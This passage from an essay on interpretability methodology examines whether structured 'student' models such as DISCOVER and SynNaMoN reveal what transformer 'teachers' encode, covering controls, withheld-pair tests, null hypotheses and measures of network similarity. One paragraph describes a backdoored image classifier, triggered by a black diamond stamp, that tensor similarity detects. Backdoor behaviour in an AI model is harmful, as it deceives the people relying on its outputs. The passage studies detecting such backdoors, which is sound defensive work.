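A score based on fidelity avoids that problem, but the parser's structure may still fit only because it correlates with something simpler that the teacher uses. In sentences of the form "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word and the object is always the fifth. On these sentences, a student with syntactic roles would perfectly fit a teacher that tracks only word position. The sentences have to vary enough that word position doesn't determine syntactic role.

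McCoy and colleagues built such a test from pairs of edits to GPT-OSS. One edit moves "popular" in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" so that it describes the librarian. The other does the same in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Both move the adjective from fifth to eighth place, but the librarian is the object in the first sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If the model's vectors recorded only word order, the two edits would be interchangeable. In all eight comparisons, an edit worked substantially better on the sentence it was made for than on the other, though the size of the difference varied, so the syntactic roles were not just proxies for word positions.

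### Role schemes that contain the true one

A student can also fit because its role scheme is richer than the teacher's. In lists of up to six letters, bidirectional roles distinguish 21 positions (1 + 2 + … + 6), but they also fit a teacher that encodes position only from the left and so uses just six roles. A perfect score with bidirectional roles therefore doesn't show that the teacher also encodes position from the right.

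The same problem affects tree-shaped students. A SynNaMoN student with Linear modules can set each module to add up its inputs. For "old dogs bark", with the word vectors used earlier, it then returns

$$(4,0) + (0,4) + (4,4) = (8,8)$$

whichever words the tree joins first. A teacher that only adds up word vectors, and so has no syntax at all, would get a perfect score for syntactic distillability. A student with random trees would fit it equally well, which is why the comparison with random trees is essential.

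McCoy and colleagues say that isolating what the teacher encodes would require simplifying a successful student until any further cut lowered its score. They did not do this, but their comparisons still settle some cases. For most networks that interleaved letters from the two ends of a list, neither left-to-right nor right-to-left roles worked, so a good fit required the richer scheme.

### What each control rules out

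| Control | What stays the same | What it rules out if it does much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words student | the words | the words alone explain the fit |
| Student with shuffled or random trees | the words and the use of a tree | any tree would do |
| Student with as many parameters but another structure | the flexibility | flexibility explains the fit |
| The real student on an untrained teacher | the student and the teacher's architecture | the architecture produces the fit without any learning |

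Random trees are a weaker control than a consistent wrong rule, such as always branching to the right. A student whose trees are random for each sentence has to treat similar sentences differently, so it may fit worse than a student with the correct trees simply because it is inconsistent. The right-branching rule is an especially strong control in English, where Murty and colleagues found that its trees often resemble the correct ones.

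The bag-of-words student's good scores on networks that sort letters show that the method doesn't automatically favour students with more structure.

The evidence about parameter counts is also encouraging, with some reservations. Neighbour roles, which identify a letter's position by the letters on either side, fit worse than bidirectional roles in all 12 combinations of architecture and task, even though there are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 bidirectional ones. The two students differ less in size than in number of roles, because both have the same large matrix $W$. By my count, the neighbour student has about 41,000 parameters, roughly one and a half times as many as the other. It also has less training data for each role, has to distinguish 729 roles with vectors of only 20 numbers, and cannot distinguish AAABAA from AABAAA, since both lists contain the same filler-role pairs. McCoy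 and colleagues doubt that this last problem explains much, because neighbour roles did fairly well on one kind of network that reversed lists.

Two other comparisons avoid some of these difficulties. Left-to-right and right-to-left students each have six roles, and so the same number of parameters, but their scores often differed widely. In the lists of nouns given to language models, a scheme that identified each word by the one before it had 301 roles and scored worse than a bidirectional scheme with 12. No noun occurred twice in a list, so both schemes contained enough information to recover the order.

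The sorting networks are a counterexample. Sorting does not depend on the order of the input or on a letter's neighbours, yet neighbour roles gave the best fit for two of the four architectures (0.935 for the recurrent network and 0.979 for the bottleneck transformer). McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may mix several kinds of positional information. Alternatively, the additional roles may have helped the student fit irregularities in the teacher's vectors. The student's size could therefore affect a close comparison, even though it does not decide every one.

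Some of the comparisons in GPT-OSS were close. Task-specific roles beat roles based on word order in all six tasks, but had the larger number of roles in five:

| Task | Word-order roles | Task-specific roles |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 94 | 185 |
| Syllogisms | 1,956 | 1,772 |
| Predicting program output | 1,329 | 3,771 |
| Making a sentence passive | 993 | 1,130 |
| Changing tense | 993 | 1,130 |
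| Forming a question | 1,038 | 1,283 |

For programs, a simpler task-specific scheme with only 99 roles still scored slightly higher than the word-order scheme with 1,329. On the three language tasks, the task-specific scheme was only slightly better, so the role counts are a more serious concern there. For the passive and tense tasks, the paired edits are better evidence than the scores, but there were no such edits for questions.

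### The test on withheld pairs

None of these controls rules out a student that has memorised a vector for each filler-role pair. To detect this, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs from the student's training. For example, a student might see the letter C in every position but third, then have to produce a vector for a list in which C is third. The teacher's training was unrestricted, because the test concerns how the teacher's vectors are organised, not whether the teacher can handle new combinations.

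A lookup table has no entry for a pair that was not in its training data. The student can construct the missing vector only if the teacher encodes C consistently across positions and the third position consistently across letters.

Some answers will be right by luck, so the test needs a baseline. Suppose the list is AKCDPT and the student has never seen A first, C third or D fourth. Assume that it represents K, P and T correctly and that the decoder can also tell that the remaining letters are A, C and D. The decoder then has three letters for three gaps. It has three choices for the first gap, two for the second and one for the last, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, and only one is correct. With $n$ withheld pairs, the chance of a correct answer is

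$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

or 1, 0.5, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.008 for one to five pairs. A single withheld pair tests nothing, because the last letter must go in the last gap. This is a demanding baseline because it assumes that the student gets everything except the order right. If the decoder had to guess the letters as well, its chance with three withheld pairs would be 1 in 17,576.

The researchers also had to prevent indirect hints. A student that never saw A at the start of a six-letter list could still learn about that position from A at the start of a five-letter list, so they withheld A from first place in lists of every length and from sixth place counted from the right. For sentences, they used one fixed pattern so that a noun withheld from a syntactic position could not appear at the same word position under a different syntactic label.

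Finally, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{MSE}} + \lambda\big(\lVert F\rVert_{2,1} + \lVert R\rVert_{2,1}\big)$$

$F$ contains the filler vectors and $R$ the role vectors, with one row per coordinate. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{2,1}$ sums the lengths of the rows, so the penalty pushes entire coordinates to zero. With fewer coordinates, the student can no longer give each pair its own cell and has to reuse what it learns about fillers and roles.

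The penalty made a large difference for the period vectors of language models. With five pairs withheld, students for the three models used to choose the penalty's strength all scored 0.00 without it and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it, against a baseline of 0.008. Yet students without the penalty had reproduced familiar lists about as well as the real vectors did. A student can therefore score well on familiar lists without learning how fillers and roles combine, even when the teacher's vectors combine them systematically.

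In most of the experiments, McCoy and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its performance on one set of withheld pairs and used a different set for the final test. For the sentences, they reused the $\lambda$ chosen on lists. This reduces the risk that the choice of $\lambda$ builds in the desired result. A penalty also cannot help the student place an unseen pair correctly if the teacher's code for that pair is arbitrary.

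When more pairs were withheld, students of nearly all teachers scored well above the baseline. Exceptions included the first layer of some language models and the ordinary transformer that interleaved letters. That transformer's student had scored 1.0 on the examples used to choose the penalty, but those examples contained only the withheld pairs for B and E, in second and fifth place, while the final test included the ends of the list. The ends may have been harder, but the scores do not show why the student did worse.

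Arithmetic in GPT-OSS is the more interesting failure. When the researchers were choosing the penalty, the student scored 0.43 with two withheld pairs, below the baseline of 0.5. The proper baseline is probably higher still. In −2 + 3 × −4, exchanging the two factors leaves the answer unchanged, so if both are withheld, either order is correct. If the withheld numbers are spread evenly over the three positions, a third of the examples have this property, and chance alone would give

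$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.67$$

Yet 97.8% of the edits that changed a number in an arithmetic problem had succeeded. The two results are compatible, because GPT-OSS may rely on something like "3 as the second number" while encoding each such pair in its own way. Noise could also explain the failure, as could a shortage of training examples, since there were only 19 different numbers and the researchers withheld six from each position. The arithmetic results support the claim that GPT-OSS relies on filler-role pairs, but not that it forms them systematically.

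### Teachers whose structure is known

The withheld-pair test could itself give a wrong result, so McCoy and colleagues tried it on two artificial teachers whose structure they knew. One teacher's encoder was a TPR. The other's had an independent random vector for each letter in each position and encoded a list by adding up the vectors for its letters. The researchers froze both encoders at their random starting values because training might have accidentally given the second one systematic structure. They then trained a transformer decoder for each encoder to copy the list, and both decoders copied more than 99% of lists correctly.

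DISCOVER fitted both teachers well on familiar pairs. On withheld pairs, it still worked for the TPR but failed completely for the teacher with independent vectors. A good fit on familiar pairs therefore does not establish systematic binding, but testing on withheld pairs can detect when such binding is absent.

However, the check covers only the two extremes, and a trained network may lie between them. It also tests how fillers and roles combine, not which role scheme is correct. A test of syntax would need different artificial teachers, such as one that combines words along the parse tree, one that weights them by position and one that only adds them up. If SynNaMoN gave all three similar scores, its score for BERT would be weak evidence about syntax.

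### The dead salmon and the null hypothesis

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that appeared to track the people's emotions. Brain scan analysis tests many small volumes of tissue separately, and some will pass by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It cites reports that several methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction, produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

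Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of surrogate are allowed, and how to measure the error. With $q$ for a question about the network, $q(C)$ for the true answer and $S_e(q)$ for the answer of surrogate $e$, the quantity to minimise is the average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(q(C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

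A structured student fits this description. In Pandey's case, each question is what embedding the teacher gives a sentence, the allowed surrogates are networks shaped like the parse, and $D$ is the squared error. A finite sample of sentences gives only an estimate of the best surrogate and its error, so the result needs a measure of uncertainty. It also needs a null hypothesis, which describes the scores to expect if the teacher had learned nothing relevant.

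To obtain the null scores, the researcher applies the whole method to $B$ randomised versions of the network. If $k$ of them score at least as well as the real network, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, this gives 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper demonstrates the test on three probes, using 100 random versions of each network. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. This is because a random network still produces different vectors for different words, so a probe can learn which words tend to occur in favourable reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

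The result for geography was more favourable to the trained network. The researchers used probes to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's vectors for their names. For comparison, they kept the model's word embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was statistically clear. The model had therefore learned something about location beyond what its word embeddings contained, but comparing the model with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

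These experiments concern probes, so they don't show that structured students are equally prone to false positives. A student has a harder task because it must reproduce an entire vector, but it might still fit an untrained transformer well. Before training, attention is often spread fairly evenly over the words, so a sentence vector may be close to a sum of separate word contributions, which a Linear student can express.

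Such a fit would reflect a real additive structure in the untrained network's vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly notes that layers that fail the test for parts of speech may still contain the information. Comparing with an untrained teacher tests whether training produced a structure, not whether the structure is there. This matters for Pandey's question because the claim that a transformer has learned to compose meaning by syntax is a claim about training.

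The paper lists random rotations of a network's vectors as one possible null, but these would be useless for testing DISCOVER's ordinary fit, because its matrix $W$ can absorb any rotation and leave the error unchanged. The null must also repeat every choice the researcher made. Someone who tries five role schemes on the real teacher and reports the best should do the same for each random teacher, because the best of five scores will usually be better than a typical one.

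### Pandey's controls

Pandey used three partial controls: the normalised score, the three kinds of module and the nonsense noun pairs. None changes or removes the tree. The study had no bag-of-words student, students with shuffled or random trees, student of equal size with a different structure, or untrained teacher. So even if a student scored far better than any in the table, it would be unclear whether the fit came from syntax, from the words or from the general form of transformer embeddings. Pandey also did not systematically withhold words from particular grammatical positions.

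SynNaMoN would suit that last test well. It takes its word vectors from the teacher, so it already has a vector for any word that appears in a new position. For instance, one could remove all training sentences with "dog" in the object and keep those with "dog" in the subject. If the student still predicted embeddings for sentences with "dog" in the object, its modules would have learned something more general than a list of word-position pairs.

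### A design for a new teacher

The following experiment would show whether a student's fit to a new sentence-embedding transformer reflects syntax that the transformer has learned.

1. *Calibrate the score on artificial teachers.* Build one that combines words by the parse, one that uses only word positions and one that adds up the words. Continue only if the planned comparisons tell them apart.
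2. *Choose sentences that separate the hypotheses.* In "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the librarian", the correct parse groups the first five words together. A tree that always branches to the right instead groups "tutor recognizes the librarian".
3. *Train five students on the same data.* Give them correct trees, right-branching trees, trees shuffled between sentences of equal length, word positions without a tree, and a bag of words. Match their parameter counts and give each the same amount of tuning.
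4. *Score them on new sentences and withheld combinations.* Include a student that always returns the average embedding, and use separate data for tuning and for the final score.
5. *Repeat the procedure on 20 randomised teachers.* Keep the trained word embeddings and randomise the layers above them. For each teacher, calculate how far the student with correct trees beats the best control.

This would take 105 training runs for one kind of module, compared with the 15 in Pandey's main table, but that is manageable for students of this size.

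The test is how much better the student scores with the correct trees than with the best control. If this lead is larger for the trained teacher than for all 20 randomised ones, the transformer has learned to make its embeddings depend on syntax, or on something indistinguishable from syntax in these sentences. If the lead is the same for the randomised teachers, training did not produce it. If there is no lead, even an excellent fit is not evidence for the parse tree.

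## Can teacher and student agree on outputs and differ inside?

A structured student that beats all its controls has captured something real about its teacher's outputs. But the two may still disagree on untested inputs, or reach the same outputs by different steps. A student with the right structure can also fit badly if its training goes wrong, so a poor fit doesn't prove that the structure is wrong.

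### Agreement that stops at the edge of the test data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied whether a close match between a model and its simplified version holds when the inputs change. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The trained networks did this perfectly for familiar arrangements and almost perfectly for new ones. When the nesting was deeper than in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

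Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention, which picks out the opening bracket. Attention compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. In one version, they kept only the few directions along which these vectors vary most in a sample of training strings. With four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which was still almost always right.

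Another version sent all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A researcher relying on this version would therefore have overestimated how well the network generalises, while one relying on the other simplification would have underestimated it.

The failures on new arrangements probably occur because the strongest directions record coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. Such features are enough for shallow strings. After `( [ ]`, the next bracket to close is the round one, which is the only one at an odd depth. After `( [ { } ]`, the curly brackets are also at an odd depth (three) and are more recent, so a network that could only tell odd from even would try to close the curly bracket again. Pandey's sentences have trees of height 4 or 5, so, as with the shorter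 string, a wrong account has few chances to fail on them.

Larger transformers trained on Java code showed a similar gap. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, and the simplified model agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, cut agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference to agreement, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

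All these networks were small, and each simplification changed only one component. But each simplified network kept most of the original's parameters, which a student trained from scratch does not have.

A student can also generalise where its teacher does not. McCoy and colleagues point out that neural networks often handle new combinations of familiar parts badly, even though their vectors look compositional. Kim and Linzen found, for example, that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues offer word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, as a possible model of how this happens. Although word2vec stores an independent vector for each word, the trained vectors satisfy analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have given it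 a suitable vector.

A formula fitted to the other words would still predict a sensible vector for "queen", and so overestimate word2vec. The test on withheld filler-role pairs does not detect this error, because it withholds pairs only from the student. To test whether a formula predicts the teacher's behaviour on new combinations, a researcher has to withhold those pairs from the teacher's training as well, which is practical only for small teachers.

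### Similar answers from different components

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the internals of the 12-layer GPT-2 with those of its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. The task was to continue a number sequence embedded in text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They disabled one attention head at a time and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right number over the last number given.

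| What the head does | Fall in GPT-2 | Fall in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated elements | 28% | no such head |
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves the numbers to the final position | 42% | 73% |
| Attends to the last number to find its successor | 35% | 78% |

The student also seemed to merge the work of two late MLPs into one, and it had no counterpart to an MLP that pushed GPT-2 towards the wrong number. Training on outputs had not reproduced the teacher part by part. But the student could not have been an exact copy, because it had half as many layers, and it kept three of the four kinds of head. The two networks work in much the same way at the level of "detect the numbers, move them, find the successor", so a structural claim at that level would hold for both networks, but a claim about which component does what would not.

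To compare models automatically, Haskins and Adams pair each teacher component $c_T$ with the most similar student component $c_S$ and compute

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

$M$ is the set of component pairs, $S$ is the similarity of the two components' activity, and $I$ is the effect of disabling a component, relative to the largest such effect in its model. On number sequences, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.945 and BERT with its student DistilBERT scored 0.887, even though BERT and DistilBERT differed less in average preference for the right answer than the two GPT-2 models did. Haskins and Adams conclude that performance gaps are a poor guide to internal similarity.

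The results support that conclusion, but they don't cleanly show equal outputs from different internals, because the outputs also differed. DistilBERT slightly preferred the wrong number, whereas BERT preferred the right one. A high score does not seem to guarantee that two models give the same answers. With number words instead of digits, the GPT-2 pair still scored 0.940, although the reported averages imply that one of the two models favoured the wrong word.

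In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ask when an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, can explain a closed one. Their surrogates are ordinary language models, not trained to imitate the target. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about a passage and recorded each model's log-odds, $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. If two models rely on the same evidence, the same deletions should change their log-odds.

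The median $r^2$ between two models was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for their responses to deletions, falling to 0.168 when only a single word was deleted. At first sight, this suggests that the models' answers are more alike than the reasons behind them.

Part of the difference arises because the comparison pools questions with different correct answers. Two competent models both say "yes" to one group of questions and "no" to another, and this alone produces a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for reactions. Among the subset that both models answered correctly, the median for log-odds fell to 0.214 and the median for reactions rose to 0.559. Much of the agreement on outputs therefore came from shared competence. Stanton and colleagues address this confound with a control student from an independent teacher.

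The attention result is a reason to be cautious about internal matches. Among the open models, attention patterns were very similar (median $r^2$ of 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of another's responses to deletions (0.002). Pandey proposed checking the teacher's attention for signs of the parse tree, but if attention is such a poor guide to what affects the answer, finding the tree there would not show that the teacher uses it.

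Surrogates can still be useful for particular inputs. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single part most strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a word-overlap rule. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was a good surrogate.

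### How many explanations fit one network

Many different explanations can pass even an exact test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "$x$ or $y$, but not both" and "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$", which give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

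The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. For each of two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. Starting from the network instead of an algorithm, they found 85 parts that each computed XOR on their own. The units in each part could be labeled with logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways.

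Larger networks had even more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

Some of these explanations are compatible, although Méloux and colleagues count them as distinct. If a network computes "$x$ or $y$" in two places, an account that points to either place is correct but incomplete. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases that could rule an explanation out. When the networks had to learn several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling noticeably after four functions. A language model has to learn far more than these networks did, but it also has far more places where an algorithm might seem to fit.

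For DISCOVER, it is possible to calculate one source of ambiguity. The small example used to introduce the formula had a matrix $W$ that added the first number in the table to the fourth and the second to the third. For a filler $(f_1,f_2)$ and a role $(r_1,r_2)$, this gives

$$(f_1r_1+f_2r_2,\; f_1r_2+f_2r_1)$$

which is circular convolution, the operation that holographic reduced representations use to bind a filler to a role. Another scheme, Multiply-Add-Permute, multiplies the two vectors number by number and gets $(f_1r_1, f_2r_2)$. To reproduce that, $W$ keeps the first and fourth numbers and drops the others. DISCOVER could fit a teacher that used either scheme perfectly.

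Nor can the researcher identify the scheme by inspecting the fitted $W$. For any invertible matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$W(f\otimes r) = W(A\otimes B)^{-1}\,(Af\otimes Br)$$

so a different set of filler and role vectors with a different $W$ gives exactly the same output. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit, because their hypothesis concerns only what the schemes have in common: multiplication binds fillers to roles, and addition combines the results. Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, argues separately that the tensor product is the most general and expressive representation of this kind. That generality makes it a good tool for finding out whether any such scheme is present, and a poor one for finding out which.

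### Poor fits and failed training

Stanton and colleagues show that a poor fit is also ambiguous, because a student can fail to match its teacher even when the two share an architecture. In one experiment, they distilled ResNet-20, a small image classifier, into a network with an identical architecture. After 300 passes through the training images, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of those images. After 5,000 passes, agreement was only 83.3%.

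They then gave the student a head start. With $\theta_t$ for the teacher's parameters and $\theta_r$ for random ones, the student began at

$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r$$

For $\lambda$ up to 0.25, training still ended in a poor match. At 0.375, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A perfect solution existed, but the optimiser could find it only when training started near it. Starting the student from the teacher's initial parameters did not change agreement on new images.

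More data only partly solves the problem. With extra images, students matched the teacher better on new inputs but worse on the images used for distillation, because there was more to match. Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity in text classification. In language models, Ramesh and colleagues found that distillation brought students closer to the teacher than ordinary fine-tuning did, but fidelity remained low. Some of this may be because a smaller student doesn't always have the capacity to copy its teacher.

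A structured student has a different architecture from its teacher, so it cannot start near the teacher's parameters. The researcher can instead build an artificial teacher from the student's own architecture, with randomly chosen modules, and train a fresh student to imitate it. Some setting of the student's parameters must match this teacher exactly. If the fresh student can't match it even on the training data, the optimiser has failed, and a poor fit to the real teacher is weak evidence about the hypothesis.

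One can also calculate a lower bound on the training error of any student with Linear modules. If paths through the tree with a step in common no longer have to share a factor, finding the best matrix for each path and the best constant for each tree is an ordinary least-squares problem. It has an exact solution, and the error of that solution is the lower bound. If the solution fits badly, better training would not have helped, and either the trees or the assumption of linearity must be wrong. The check needs plenty of data, because with only 1,250 sentences the unrestricted matrices could fit almost anything.

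### What a restricted student rules out

Defenders of structured distillation can answer much of this by pointing to how little a restricted student can express. For example, a 26-letter alphabet gives 676 two-letter lists, and an arbitrary code could choose each list's vector independently. A formula with one role for each position instead adds a contribution from the first letter to one from the second, so the vectors for 51 suitably chosen lists determine the other 625. If the formula predicts those 625 correctly, its flexibility cannot explain the match.

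The argument is sound, but the restriction applies only to how the vectors relate to the inputs, not to the steps that produce them. The flat teacher and the tree-shaped teacher satisfy the same equations on "old dogs bark". A tighter restriction excludes more codes, but if two procedures produce the same code, it can't rule out one without the other.

Matching the teacher at many internal points rules out more rival procedures, because a rival then has to agree with the teacher at each point and not only at the output. The GPT-OSS-20b experiment is the best example, since the formulas had to work at every token in the variable part of the input and in all 25 layers. This excludes any account in which the structure appears only in the final layer. However, McCoy and colleagues fitted each layer separately, so the formulas don't explain how one layer's vectors lead to the next. They leave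 how a network produces this structure to future work. A student whose state at one layer also had to predict the next would exclude more rival procedures.

### Defining sameness

The dispute partly depends on what it means for two networks to work the same way. Two papers from 2026 propose definitions that a researcher can test without first writing down the algorithm.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test two networks for this, they generate variants of each that should keep its algorithm, for instance by altering components that don't affect the task. They then check whether each network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations.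 With $s$ for the number of times the network's own variant is closer, over $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the networks share an algorithm, each comparison is like a coin toss, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and generated 100 transformers for each program. Pairs of transformers with the same program scored high. The four programs that sort the list averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with the two that count. The method also worked reasonably well on a task that earlier researchers had analysed in real language models. GPT-2 and Pythia models, which solve the task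 with different circuits, averaged 0.13 across the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

Two things limit its use for structured students. Making the variants for a real model requires knowing which components matter, and the XOR results suggest that this question may have many answers. The calibration also compared transformers with transformers, so a tree-shaped student could score low simply because its design is different.

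*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by their weights. It aims for a measure that doesn't depend on a set of test inputs, ignores differences in weights that leave the function unchanged, and is practical for large networks. The proposed measure, tensor similarity, works only for networks built from additions and multiplications, so that each output is a polynomial in the inputs. Ordinary transformers must be modified to fit this form, and the paper cites evidence that the modified versions perform comparably. Two networks of this form score 1 exactly when one's output is the same positive multiple of the other's on every possible input.

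Tensor similarity can reveal differences that appear only on untested inputs. In one experiment, an image classifier was trained to read house numbers and then given a backdoor, so that it read any image stamped with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change. Tensor similarity detected it without using any images and traced it to the output for 9.

The measure does not address the problem of different steps, though. One network might compute $x_1x_2$ with a single multiplication, and another as

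$$\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The functions are identical, so the score is 1, even though the second network computes two squares that the first never does. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the measure as verifying that two networks have the same internal logic, but their proof covers only the function as a whole. To compare steps, someone would have to decide which parts of the two networks match and apply the measure to those parts.

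### Choosing between rival accounts of one teacher

The most direct way to settle the dispute for a given teacher is to train rival students and look for sentences on which they disagree. Suppose one student follows the parse tree, another uses only word positions, and both fit the teacher well on ordinary sentences. The researcher can search for the sentences on which their predictions differ most and run the teacher on them. In the averaging example, "dogs bark loudly" was such a sentence. A few hundred such sentences would be more informative than many thousands on which the students agree.

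Some rival accounts of the teacher give the same output for every sentence because they compute the same function. Their predictions about interventions can still differ. Only an account in which the teacher builds phrases predicts that swaps will work for "old dogs" at some layer but fail at earlier layers and for "dogs bark". If the swaps succeed exactly where the tree predicts, a sceptic needs a new account that predicts the same pattern. If they succeed equally well everywhere, the student's good fit is evidence only about the teacher's function and how its vectors are organised.

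Two accounts may still agree on every input and every intervention that anyone can specify. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Either account is enough to predict or edit the teacher, but choosing one as the true description of its steps would require a reason beyond the experiments. Simplicity did not single out an explanation even in the XOR network.
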